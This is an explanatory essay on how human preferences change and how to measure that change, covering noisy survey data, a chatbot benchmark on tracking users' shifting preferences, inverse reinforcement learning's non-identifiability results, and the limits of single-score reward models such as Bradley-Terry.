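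The participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, about things such as spicy food, crowds and competition. They did this seven times, about two weeks apart. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again. The surveys collected 83,024 ratings in total.

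Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition. The result depends heavily on the threshold.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events that "changed preferences" |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
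| 4 points | 6.6% |

The calculation doesn't separate change from noise. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more by mistake, independently of the others, about 17.5% of events would pass the test even if no preference had changed. An error rate of 13% would be high for moves that large, but careless answers often come from the same few people, and then a lower average rate could produce the same result. In the events that passed, an average of 2.6 ratings moved, compared with the 2.2 expected if mistakes were independent. This could mean that events changed several related preferences at once, or that some participants were careless about all six.

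The survey included people whose planned event was cancelled or postponed, who could serve as a comparison group. If their ratings changed just as often, the events probably weren't the cause. Li and colleagues left these cases out of their calculation. Participants also chose the six preferences they thought the event might affect, so the 17.5% doesn't apply to preferences in general.

The participants weren't typical of the public either. All but one were between 18 and 39, as far as the published age groups show, and 139 of the 160 worked in data annotation or AI training. This makes the survey less useful for studying the public, but perhaps more useful for studying the people who label answers for reward models.

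### Simulated users who outgrow a preference

The chatbot test contains no conversations with these participants. Li and colleagues used the survey only to set how often a life event changes preferences in their simulation (15% of the time) and how large the changes are.

Three language models generated 120 users each. A program gives each user a profile and a set of linked preferences, such as a diet that affects the choice of restaurants. It then creates six months of conversations with an assistant. When a life event changes a user's preferences, a language model writes the event and new values for two to five linked preferences. The user mentions the event in a short conversation but doesn't mention the new preferences. The program generates later conversations from the updated preferences, so some contain clues to what the user now wants.

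One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, owns a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant's comforting imagery about artisans restoring a temple mural. Her restaurant then has a fire and later wins a heritage award, and in the program's record her preferred form of support changes from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The chatbot under test has to pick the best of five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, while a story about an advocate walking to City Hall fits her earlier preference.

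Li and colleagues had five language models try each question without the conversations and kept only the questions that all five got wrong, which left 4,245 of 45,006. To answer one, a chatbot had to read a history that was, on average, about as long as a 400-page book.

The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Models can score below chance because the filter removes questions whose answer looks obvious without the history, so the most natural-looking reply to the remaining questions tends to be wrong.

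On average, the models correctly identified only 25.1% of changed preferences and 27.9% of unchanged ones. Most of their errors therefore can't be due to a failure to update.

Li and colleagues also looked for outdated beliefs by measuring the share of wrong answers that matched the old preference. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, this share would be 25%. The average was 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%. But almost all of the excess came from questions written by OpenAI's o3, one of the three language models that wrote the test. The share was 38.2% on o3's questions, 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The general tendency to choose outdated preferences is therefore weaker than the result across all 25 models suggests.

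A further experiment shows more clearly that models fail to infer changes in preferences. Li and colleagues asked two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions about changed preferences and gave them only the relevant conversations, so they didn't have to search through months of chat. This didn't improve their accuracy.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
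|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

The models did much better when the user stated her new preference in one sentence. Without that sentence, they often failed to infer the change from the evidence they were given. Even with it, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong, so some of the difficulty must lie elsewhere, for instance in identifying which reply fits a preference.

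When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten passages that a search ranked most similar to the question, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to about 40–42%, depending on the search method. This kind of search is unlikely to match a request for encouragement with an earlier conversation about a restaurant fire, because the two have few words in common.

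Whether the models were wrong to keep the old preference depends partly on whether the life event implies the new one. Li and colleagues checked this with 60 questions, for which three people who knew the old preference read the conversation about the event and chose among the five possible values. The majority picked the program's new value 86.7% of the time. This is good evidence that readers can guess what the program had recorded, but it isn't evidence that a real restaurant owner would stop liking stories after a fire.

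In the survey of real people, large shifts followed fewer than one in five events. An assistant whose only evidence of a change is such an event would therefore usually be right to keep the old preference, or to ask. Errors are harder to excuse when later conversations express the new preference. On those questions, GPT-6 Astra was still right only 35.2% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, compared with 20.2% and 51.4% when the event was the only clue.

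### Attitudes to risk over twenty years

For longer intervals, the best evidence comes from panel surveys, in which the same people answer questions repeatedly over years. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 33 such panels with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference, or willingness to take risks. Some measures are based on whether people say they like taking risks, some on how often they report drinking, smoking or gambling, and others on tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

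Unlike the studies above, this one separates reliability from change. Bagaïni and colleagues use a model in which only part of what people want can change. It gives the correlation between two measurements taken t years apart as

correlation = reliability × (1 − c + c × s^t)

where c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s, which lies between 0 and 1, is how well this changeable part persists from one year to the next. For example, with a reliability of 0.6, c at 0.5 and s at 0.8, the correlation is 0.6 for two measurements taken almost together. It falls to 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten, but never goes below 0.30. The model can therefore describe people who keep returning to a baseline, which Heise's can't.

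The estimated reliability was 0.61 for questions about liking risk, 0.60 for reports of risky habits and 0.25 for tasks. A researcher who gave people the same lottery task twice in one afternoon should therefore expect the results to correlate at only about 0.25. A correlation of 0.2 a year later would not show that people's appetite for risk had changed much.

Reliability also varied widely within a single type of measure. Among reports of habits, it was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for ethical risks. The interval between measurements accounted for 6.8% of the variation in Bagaïni and colleagues' 74,264 correlations, less than the area of life asked about (13.5%) or the particular survey panel (18.8%).

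Like Heise's method, this one would miss a whole population becoming more cautious. The measures may not all capture the same preference, since they agreed poorly with one another, much like the students' prices and choices for the same bets.

### Treatment near the end of life

Doctors often ask seriously ill patients to record in advance which treatments they want, on the assumption that their wishes won't change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that tested this assumption with a total of 5,711 patients. The studies asked about preferences such as whether to have life-sustaining treatment and where to die. In 10 of the 25 studies, more than half of the patients changed their answer at least once.

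The review didn't separate unreliable answers from changed preferences, and noise can easily inflate an "at least once" measure. A patient who never changes her mind about resuscitation might, like the labeller in the last section, give the wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance that her answers would differ at least once is 18% if doctors ask her twice, 34% if they ask four times and 52% if they ask seven times.

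This matches the review's statistics surprisingly well. The studies asked patients between two and seven times. Among the 15 studies of good quality, each additional round of questions went with a 7-point increase in the share of patients who changed. In the imaginary patient's case, each additional question adds 6.8 points on average. The total length of a study, by contrast, showed no association with the share who changed, though one would expect lasting changes to accumulate over time. Murali and colleagues conclude that preferences are highly dynamic and that two interviews miss many of the changes. Their regression fits this reading, but it fits noise just as well. (When a study reported several figures, they also used the highest.)

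Noise can't easily explain every finding in the review, however. In one study, recently hospitalised patients were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless moved towards wanting a better quality of life over a longer one. Random mistakes wouldn't shift answers mostly in one direction. But some patients may have changed their beliefs rather than what they ultimately want. In one study, for example, patients with an inaccurate understanding of their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. They may have wanted more time all along and misjudged what the treatment could give them.

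Some wishes about care are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times in 24 weeks how important six things were to them. For extending life, 61% gave a stable answer. For each of the other five, which included being comfortable and staying independent, at least 80% did. This comparison is fairer than most because the same people answered all six questions over the same period. But opinion on extending life was also more divided, with 32% to 43% rating it important at any one time. If many people were close to the line between important and unimportant, small errors would have been enough to move them across it.

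### Comparing the figures

| Preference | Interval | Measure | Result | Is noise separated from change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets a kidney (52 people) | Two weeks | Share of answers that depart from the person's usual one | 1% or less on easy pairs, 12% to 14% on hard ones | No |
| Who gets a kidney (404 people) | About eight days | The same | 6% to 20%, depending on the pair | No, but the data would allow it |
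| Everyday preferences (160 people) | Two weeks around an event | Share of events after which two to five of six ratings moved by at least three points | 17.5% | No |
| Importance of aspects of care | 24 weeks | Share of people with a stable answer throughout | 61% for extending life, at least 80% for the rest | No |
| Treatment near the end of life | Up to six years | Share of patients who changed at least once | More than half in 10 of 25 studies | No |
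| Attitudes to risk | Up to about 20 years | Correlations over time, split into reliability and change | Reliability of 0.61, 0.60 and 0.25 for three types of measure | Yes |

These studies measure change in different ways, so their results don't show whether dying patients change their minds more than people who allocate kidneys. For example, the imaginary patient who never changes her mind would have an instability of about 10% on the kidney measure, but in a study that asked her seven times she would more likely than not count as having changed. The reliability figures for risk aren't rates of change.

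The questions also differ in difficulty. Within the larger kidney study, average instability was more than three times as high for the hardest pair as for the easiest, even though the people, the measure and the eight-day period were the same. A survey about dying at home might therefore find more or less change than one about kidneys simply because its questions were harder or easier.

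## Can behaviour alone show what has changed in a person?

A study with enough waves can show that someone's choices have changed by more than noise would explain, but not what caused the change. Suppose Ruth ordered salads at her office canteen all spring and burgers all summer. With dozens of orders in each season, random slips can't explain the difference. An assistant that orders lunch for her has to decide how to interpret the change.

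### Four explanations of one change

Ruth may have come to enjoy burgers more. She may have read that they are less unhealthy than she thought. She may still intend to eat salads but give in more easily at the counter. Or the canteen may have started making worse salads, in which case nothing about Ruth has changed.

A simple formula shows how all four can produce the same record. Let the difference between the burger's score and the salad's be

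difference = t − w × h + m

where t is how much more she enjoys the burger, h is the harm she believes it does, w is the weight that harm carries when she decides, and m is any advantage the burger has gained from changes in the menu. In spring, t was 2, w was 1, h was 4 and m was 0. The difference was −2, so the Bradley-Terry model has her picking the burger 12% of the time. In summer the difference is +2, and she picks it 88% of the time. A rise of 4 in t would do this, but so would a fall of 4 in h, a fall in w from 1 to 0, or a rise of 4 in m.

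All the explanations give the same probability of a burger at an ordinary lunch, so observing another such lunch can't distinguish them. Three other decisions can, assuming that ordering a day ahead makes the person give health its full weight again.

| What changed | Ordinary lunch | Lunch ordered the day before | After convincing evidence that burgers are as harmful as she once thought | With the spring menu back |
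|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Belief about health | 88% | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Self-control | 88% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Menu | 88% | 88% | 88% | 12% |

The assistant could also ask Ruth whether she enjoys burgers more than she used to, whether she thinks they are bad for her, whether she regrets them afterwards, and whether she would still order the old salad. A result between 12% and 88% would suggest a mixture of causes. For example, if t had risen by 2 and h had fallen by 2, the evidence about health would bring her to 50%.

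In the table, a new taste is the explanation left after ruling out the others, so a fifth explanation, such as a new colleague who always suggests burgers, could easily be mistaken for it. The options on offer also limit what choices can show. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) works out which rankings an experimenter can tell apart with a given set of menus. If the canteen always offers burgers, salad and soup, and Ruth always takes the burger, her orders can't show whether salad has also fallen below soup.

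Ruth isn't hungry when she orders a day ahead, but she is at the counter. If she orders a salad the day before and a burger at noon, her self-control may have failed, or hunger may have changed what she wants. Her orders are the same either way, so they can't show whether the burger was a mistake.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle this kind of disagreement. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's actions and infers the rewards she is pursuing.

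They describe a person with two parts. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns those rewards into behaviour, and includes all her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The result is her policy, π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the policy π and the environment perfectly. It could predict every order in the table above, so watching Ruth for longer would teach it nothing. Its task is to infer the right p and R from π.

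Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy π, because the planner could be one that produces π regardless of the rewards. With such a planner, Ruth would order a burger whatever she wanted.

A system that is wrong about a person's reward could serve that person very badly. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves for them and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result that, if the reward could be anything, then whatever the system does, there is a possible reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret.

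When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run p on R turns that program into one that produces the policy π. So no pair that fits π can be much simpler than π itself.

Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum, because a short program can build them from the policy. One gives Ruth no wants and a planner that lists what she does. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the highest reward, which makes her perfectly rational. A third reverses both parts, so Ruth receives −1 for everything she does and always picks the lowest reward.

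The same reversal works on the correct pair, whatever it is. Define the planner −p as one that takes a reward function, flips its sign and then does what p would do. Giving it −R flips the sign twice:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the burger's reward is 0.8, the salad's is 0.3 and Ruth picks the option with the higher reward, she orders the burger. She also orders the burger if the rewards are −0.8 and −0.3 and she picks the option with the lower reward. The second description takes barely more code than the first, so we can't rule it out for being more complex. But an assistant that accepted it and tried to get Ruth the highest reward would bring her salads.

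Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and their own judgements vary with the order of the questions. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on it and so is harder to dispute.

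Program length depends on the programming language. Some language would express the correct pair in a single character, but an engineer would have to know the correct pair already to design that language. Studying many people and requiring them all to share one planner wouldn't help much either. That would rule out the planner that lists Ruth's behaviour, but everyone could still share a planner that picks the lowest reward.

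Yet people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about wants and rationality that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a value-learning system needs some too.

### Extending the result to change

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single, unchanging policy. The extension below to people who change is an inference from their theorem, not a result in their paper.

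Ruth followed policy π₁ in spring and follows policy π₂ in summer. For any reward function, one planner produces π₁ and another produces π₂, so the whole change could lie in how she decides. It could also lie entirely in what she wants, because a planner that always takes the highest reward produces π₁ if it is rewarded for whatever she did in spring, and π₂ if it is rewarded for whatever she does in summer. Choosing the explanation with the fewest changes doesn't settle the question, because each explanation changes either the planner or the reward function and keeps the other.

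Even if we knew that her wants had changed, her orders wouldn't show us in which direction. The burger's reward may have risen from 0.2 to 0.8 if she picks the highest reward, or fallen from −0.2 to −0.8 if she picks the lowest. Her wants could also change without any change in behaviour, because she would place the same orders if her way of choosing (p) and her rewards (R) both reversed.

In this framework, a new taste is a change in R, while a new belief and weaker self-control are both changes in p. A new menu is a change in the environment, which the theorem takes as known. It is therefore the easiest of the four explanations to check, provided the assistant records what the canteen offered as well as what Ruth ordered.

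### The case for constant tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes stay the same over time and are similar between people. On this view, an economist should explain a change in behaviour by looking for changes in prices and incomes, both broadly defined.

Their argument relies on a distinction between what people buy and what they ultimately want. People buy concert tickets because they want to appreciate music, and they produce that appreciation from tickets, time and skill. Suppose an hour of listening costs a beginner $20 in lost wages and gives her one unit of appreciation. After a year of practice, she gets two units from the same hour, so the price of a unit has fallen from $20 to $10. She consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper, even though her taste for it is the same.

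Past heroin use reduces the euphoria a user gets from each dose. Suppose a dose first gives five units of euphoria, and she takes two doses to get ten. Later a dose gives only two units, and she settles for eight, which takes four doses. She now uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though her tastes have not changed.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied". If a poster convinces Ruth that a burger contains twice as much nourishment as she thought, the price of nourishment from burgers halves for her. She then orders differently, even though her taste for nourishment hasn't changed.

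The case for assuming that tastes stay constant is that "her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour and so ends the search for causes. Assuming constant tastes can produce predictions. For instance, when a country's economy changes permanently, young people should change their habits more than old people, because they have less invested in the old ways and more years to benefit from learning new ones. This explanation doesn't need to assume that young people are more open-minded. Stigler and Becker accept that their hypothesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They also admit that they can't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

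However, the approach still has some of the freedom it was meant to remove. Nobody directly observes a listener's accumulated musical skill, and an economist who infers it from how much the person listens can explain any amount of listening.

Other economists think preferences themselves change. Fehr and Hoff, in *Tastes, Castes, and Culture*, argue that society can influence preferences directly and that opposition to explaining behaviour by changes in preferences is ill-founded. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviews evidence that economic institutions help shape people's tastes and values, which would mean that markets change some of the preferences economists use to explain them.

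*Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments on incentives for behaviour that benefits others. Payment sometimes increased this behaviour less than it would in purely selfish people, or even reduced it, possibly because it weakened altruism or a sense of duty. These results are hard for a theory based on prices to explain, since payment makes helping cheaper. But people's tastes could still be constant if paid helpers earn less admiration, because helping would then bring them less of something they have always wanted. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence against simple self-interest than against constant tastes.

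An assistant built on Stigler and Becker's rule would never conclude that Ruth's basic wants had changed. It would attribute the change to something else by assumption, without evidence from her orders.

### Assuming how people err

Most methods of reward learning assume Boltzmann rationality, in which the choice probabilities depend only on the product β × r, which stays the same if both signs change. Requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed Ruth. But if the assumption about how the person decides is wrong, the method still returns a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that this reward need not be the person's own.

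Even if people do decide this way, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their rewards. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare how economists and AI researchers handle this problem. For ten situations with two actions each, they count 211 unknowns, covering rewards, beliefs about what each action leads to and concern for the future, while behaviour supplies only ten choice probabilities.

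Even if we know Ruth's beliefs and how much she cares about the future, her behaviour may not show what she values. Suppose she gets 3 units of value from eating a burger and 2 from a salad, but burgers make her sluggish the next day, which takes away 2. Ignoring any discount for the future, the burger is worth 1 overall, so she chooses the salad. Now suppose she gets only 1 from the burger and doesn't mind being sluggish. The burger is again worth 1, so she behaves in the same way. But if the canteen introduced a burger that didn't make her sluggish, she would prefer it to the salad only in the first case.

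The general form of this ambiguity is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average h in the next situation) − h(s)

where s is the situation, a is the action, γ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, and h can be any set of numbers, one per situation. Each h gives a different reward function but the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that more data from the same environment can't remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of situations and actions, and shows that nothing else remains ambiguous except rewards for things that never happen.

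According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), when behaviour may vary over time, an engineer can choose any numbers for how valuable each situation is at each moment, and exactly one series of rewards will then fit the behaviour. Since those numbers can rise and fall, the engineer can fit changing rewards even to someone whose behaviour never changes.

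Researchers add assumptions to infer what behaviour alone doesn't show. They may assume the reward for one action in every situation, such as 0 for skipping lunch, and calculate the other rewards from it. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed reward is wrong, a model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

Another option is to observe the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that this identifies rewards up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The burger that doesn't make Ruth sluggish would provide such a test. But the proof requires her rewards to be the same in both environments, and if the new burger arrives in summer, her tastes may have changed by then. An assistant that always behaves the same way may never observe a person in a second environment. *Learning Rewards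 in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when two parties respond to each other, it can be impossible to recover a reward exactly from one fixed pair of strategies.

Researchers also need an assumption about beliefs. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. This lets researchers estimate the beliefs from data on what actually happens, but it rules out the possibility that Ruth changed a mistaken belief about burgers. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) drops this assumption in a model where paying attention takes effort. It shows that researchers can recover part of a person's utility even if her beliefs are wrong and unknown to them. They can recover another part only incompletely unless they know what she believed at the start.

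Some models allow for several kinds of error. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) gives an example in which everyone ranks the options in the same order, but some people can't tell neighbouring options apart. If the options are three lunches, the sharpest type always picks the best, the middle type picks at random between the top two, and the last type picks at random among all three. If customers choose the lunches 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, the last type must make up 45% of customers, the middle type 20% and the sharpest 35%. The calculation requires knowing the shared order and each type's rule in advance. If some customers simply prefer the third lunch, their choices are wrongly attributed to an inability to tell the lunches apart.

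### Learning the errors from data

A system can also try to learn people's biases along with their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that did this for specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. A difference between Ruth's day-ahead and counter orders would be evidence of that bias. But a researcher still has to name the bias beforehand and decide that the counter order is the mistaken one.

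Other methods learn the planner itself, either by starting with a model of random error and adjusting it, or by training on tasks where the reward is known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is known. If a server wants to win the game, her poor choices of where to serve can reveal mistaken beliefs about which serves work.

Such a method can discover errors that nobody had listed, but it assumes that people make similar errors whether or not their wants are known. The errors someone makes at tennis may differ from those they make when choosing lunch. The method also assumes that the errors stay the same over time. If the assistant learned Ruth's planner in spring and her self-control has weakened since, it will mistake the burgers she eats for a change in her tastes.

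### Asking the person

Ruth's answers to questions could distinguish between explanations that fit her orders equally well, but only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speaking is just another action, so the reversed Ruth says "I like burgers" because saying so earns her the lowest reward.

Survey answers can be useful without being accurate. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) studies surveys that ask people how likely they would be to choose something in an imagined situation, and compares their answers with their real choices. The method can still work when people systematically overstate how often they would choose salad, for example, if the hidden tastes that drive their real choices can be recovered from their answers. It then separates the effect of something like the salad's price from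 differences in taste between customers. When the answers and the choices come from separate data sets, it gives only a range for the effect.

That assumption may fail for constructed preferences, for instance if being asked about lunch makes Ruth think of her health, while standing at the counter makes her think of her hunger.

### Changing only what someone knows

Experiments can test the new-belief explanation more directly. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) describes a way to separate beliefs from wants. A researcher first learns what the person wants from choices whose outcomes don't depend on the uncertain fact, then offers bets on that fact. Ruth might choose between a prize that she gets if burgers raise blood pressure and a 30% chance of the same prize. If she prefers the bet on burgers to a 30% chance, but prefers a 40% chance to the bet, she thinks the probability is between 30%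 and 40%.

Repeating the bets in spring and summer would show whether her belief had changed. The procedure assumes that she understands the odds and values the prize equally whether or not burgers turn out to be harmful. (A year of free burgers would be a bad prize.)

Researchers can also vary the information people receive and observe how their choices respond. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people judge which of two cages a sample came from. Varying the initial odds and the composition of the cages lets researchers estimate how people combine the odds with the sample, either from reported probabilities or, with more difficulty, from choices alone. Both methods require enough variation in the information.

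In the canteen, a researcher could give an accurate leaflet about burgers and health to a random half of the customers, while keeping the menu, prices and ordering times the same for everyone. If burger orders then fell only among those who got the leaflet, the leaflet would be the cause. To conclude that it worked by changing beliefs, she would also have to assume that it did nothing else. The leaflet's accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because, as Stigler and Becker point out, a plain fact can be highly persuasive. The leaflet might also make people embarrassed to be seen with a burger. Offering the bets to both groups afterwards would help test the assumption. If the leaflet changed people's orders but not their bets, it probably worked through something other than their beliefs about health.

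## What does a single score leave out, and what could replace it?

Even when an assistant has good evidence that what someone wants has changed, it still has to store what it has learned. A reward model stores one number per option, which can erase the change completely.

### How two firm preferences become a tie

Nora has an assistant that plans her free Saturdays. Before she fell seriously ill, it asked her 100 times whether she would rather hike in the mountains or spend the day by a lake, and she chose the hike every time. She has since recovered and can hike as well as ever, but she now wants quiet days. The assistant asks her another 100 times, and she chooses the lake every time.

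The hike has now won 100 of 200 comparisons. Equal scores fit that record best, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that Nora is as likely to choose one as the other, even though she was never indifferent between them. More comparisons won't help if they come equally from both periods, but separate scores for each period could fit her answers almost perfectly.

Other explanations fit the same record. Nora may prefer hiking when she is with friends and sitting by the lake when she is alone, and the assistant may have asked about each kind of day equally often. She may want both adventure and rest but have no way of weighing them, so she presses one button this week and the other the next. Or she may have no preference at all.

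*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous answers from a two-button screen reveal only one of the three numbers it uses to describe answers to a question. That number is the average leaning, μ, which runs from −1 to 1. The share of people who pick the first option is (1 + μ)/2. The answers don't reveal persistent disagreement, τ, which measures how much individual people's leanings differ, or α, the share of answers that would be neither option if the screen allowed it. A 50:50 split therefore shows that μ is 0, but very different groups of people could have produced it.

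| What lies behind the 50:50 record | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person contradicts herself | Share who would press a third button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last two columns show how to tell the groups apart. A researcher can ask the same person a question twice to measure how often people contradict themselves. Subtracting that rate from the rate at which two people disagree gives τ/2. Adding a "neither" button measures α directly. Depending on the group, the right response is to average out the noise, personalise, or ask more questions. In simulations that Saravanan and colleagues built from their own proofs, a system given only forced choices picked the right response little more often than chance. It picked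 reliably only when the data included both repeated questions and the "neither" button.

Their model assumes that each person's leaning is stable, but Nora's isn't. If the assistant asks her twice in one afternoon, she never contradicts herself. If it asks once before the illness and once after, she contradicts herself every time, and the formula would give a τ of −1, even though τ can't be negative. The assistant can therefore detect the change in her leaning from repeated questions only if it also stores the date of each one.

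### What no set of scores can express

At any one time Nora has a clear ranking, so dated scores would describe her well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the deeper objection that even one person at one moment may have preferences that no set of scores can express.

A utility function assigns each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It therefore implies that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, a property decision theorists call completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, yet not consider them equally good.

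If the two countries had equal scores, adding $100 to one would put it ahead, but someone torn between freedom and security would probably still be torn. Philosophers often explain this by saying that the two values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people, and conclude that utility functions can only approximate what people prefer. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), Drago, Mussi and colleagues note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned completeness. Forcing a choice can also mislead the system that learns from it, because it can make a fully rational person look only partly rational, according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

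Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of users rank hike, lake, museum from best to worst, a third rank lake, museum, hike, and a third rank museum, hike, lake. Two thirds then prefer the hike to the lake, two thirds the lake to the museum, and two thirds the museum to the hike. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model can represent such a cycle, whatever formula links its scores to choices.

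Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a score leaves out reasons. Nora would probably enjoy an empty forest if she prefers the lake because it is quiet, but probably not if she prefers it because her brother fishes there. The two scores would be the same either way, so the assistant couldn't use them to predict whether she would enjoy the forest.

Treating quiet and company as weighted features in a single score assumes that people can always trade one value against another, and it doesn't explain why they accept a particular trade. Some values are also hard to treat as features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, a system has to work out what the other person is trying to achieve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately on each value, weighs the values against one another as far as she can,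 and then decides, perhaps with some pairs of options still unranked. They accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to make the trade-offs.

### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the labeller's identity, her mood or, in Nora's case, the date. They prove that Bradley-Terry training then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option its average share of wins against the others. (The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common.)

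This can produce a worse result than a tie. Suppose the assistant also asks about a museum. Before the illness, Nora ranked the hike first, the museum second and the lake third. Now she ranks the lake first, the hike second and the museum third, and 60% of the comparisons come from this later period.

| | Wins against the hike | Wins against the lake | Wins against the museum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
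| Hike | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Lake | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| Museum | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

The hike gets the highest score, although Nora now prefers the lake and has usually chosen it over the hike. The same can happen when the rankings belong to different people. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out that fitting one reward to many annotators aggregates their preferences, and can place one option above another even when most of them prefer the second.

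The rule also gives people a reason to misreport. If Nora now claimed to like the hike least, its average would fall to 40% and the lake would come first with 60%.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. If the information is worth 10 units to the 20% with low incomes and −1 to everyone else, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average. But answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

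Siththaranjan and colleagues propose storing a distribution of possible scores for each option. In one version this is a bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A leads by 2 points and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If both are 4, it predicts 64%. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels, so it can represent a score that is either very high or very low. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons, and nobody has to record the hidden context.

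To test the method, the team used Anthropic's published comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They withheld this distinction from the models and measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers. For the models that represented scores as bell curves, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. So the method can detect that information is missing but can't identify it.

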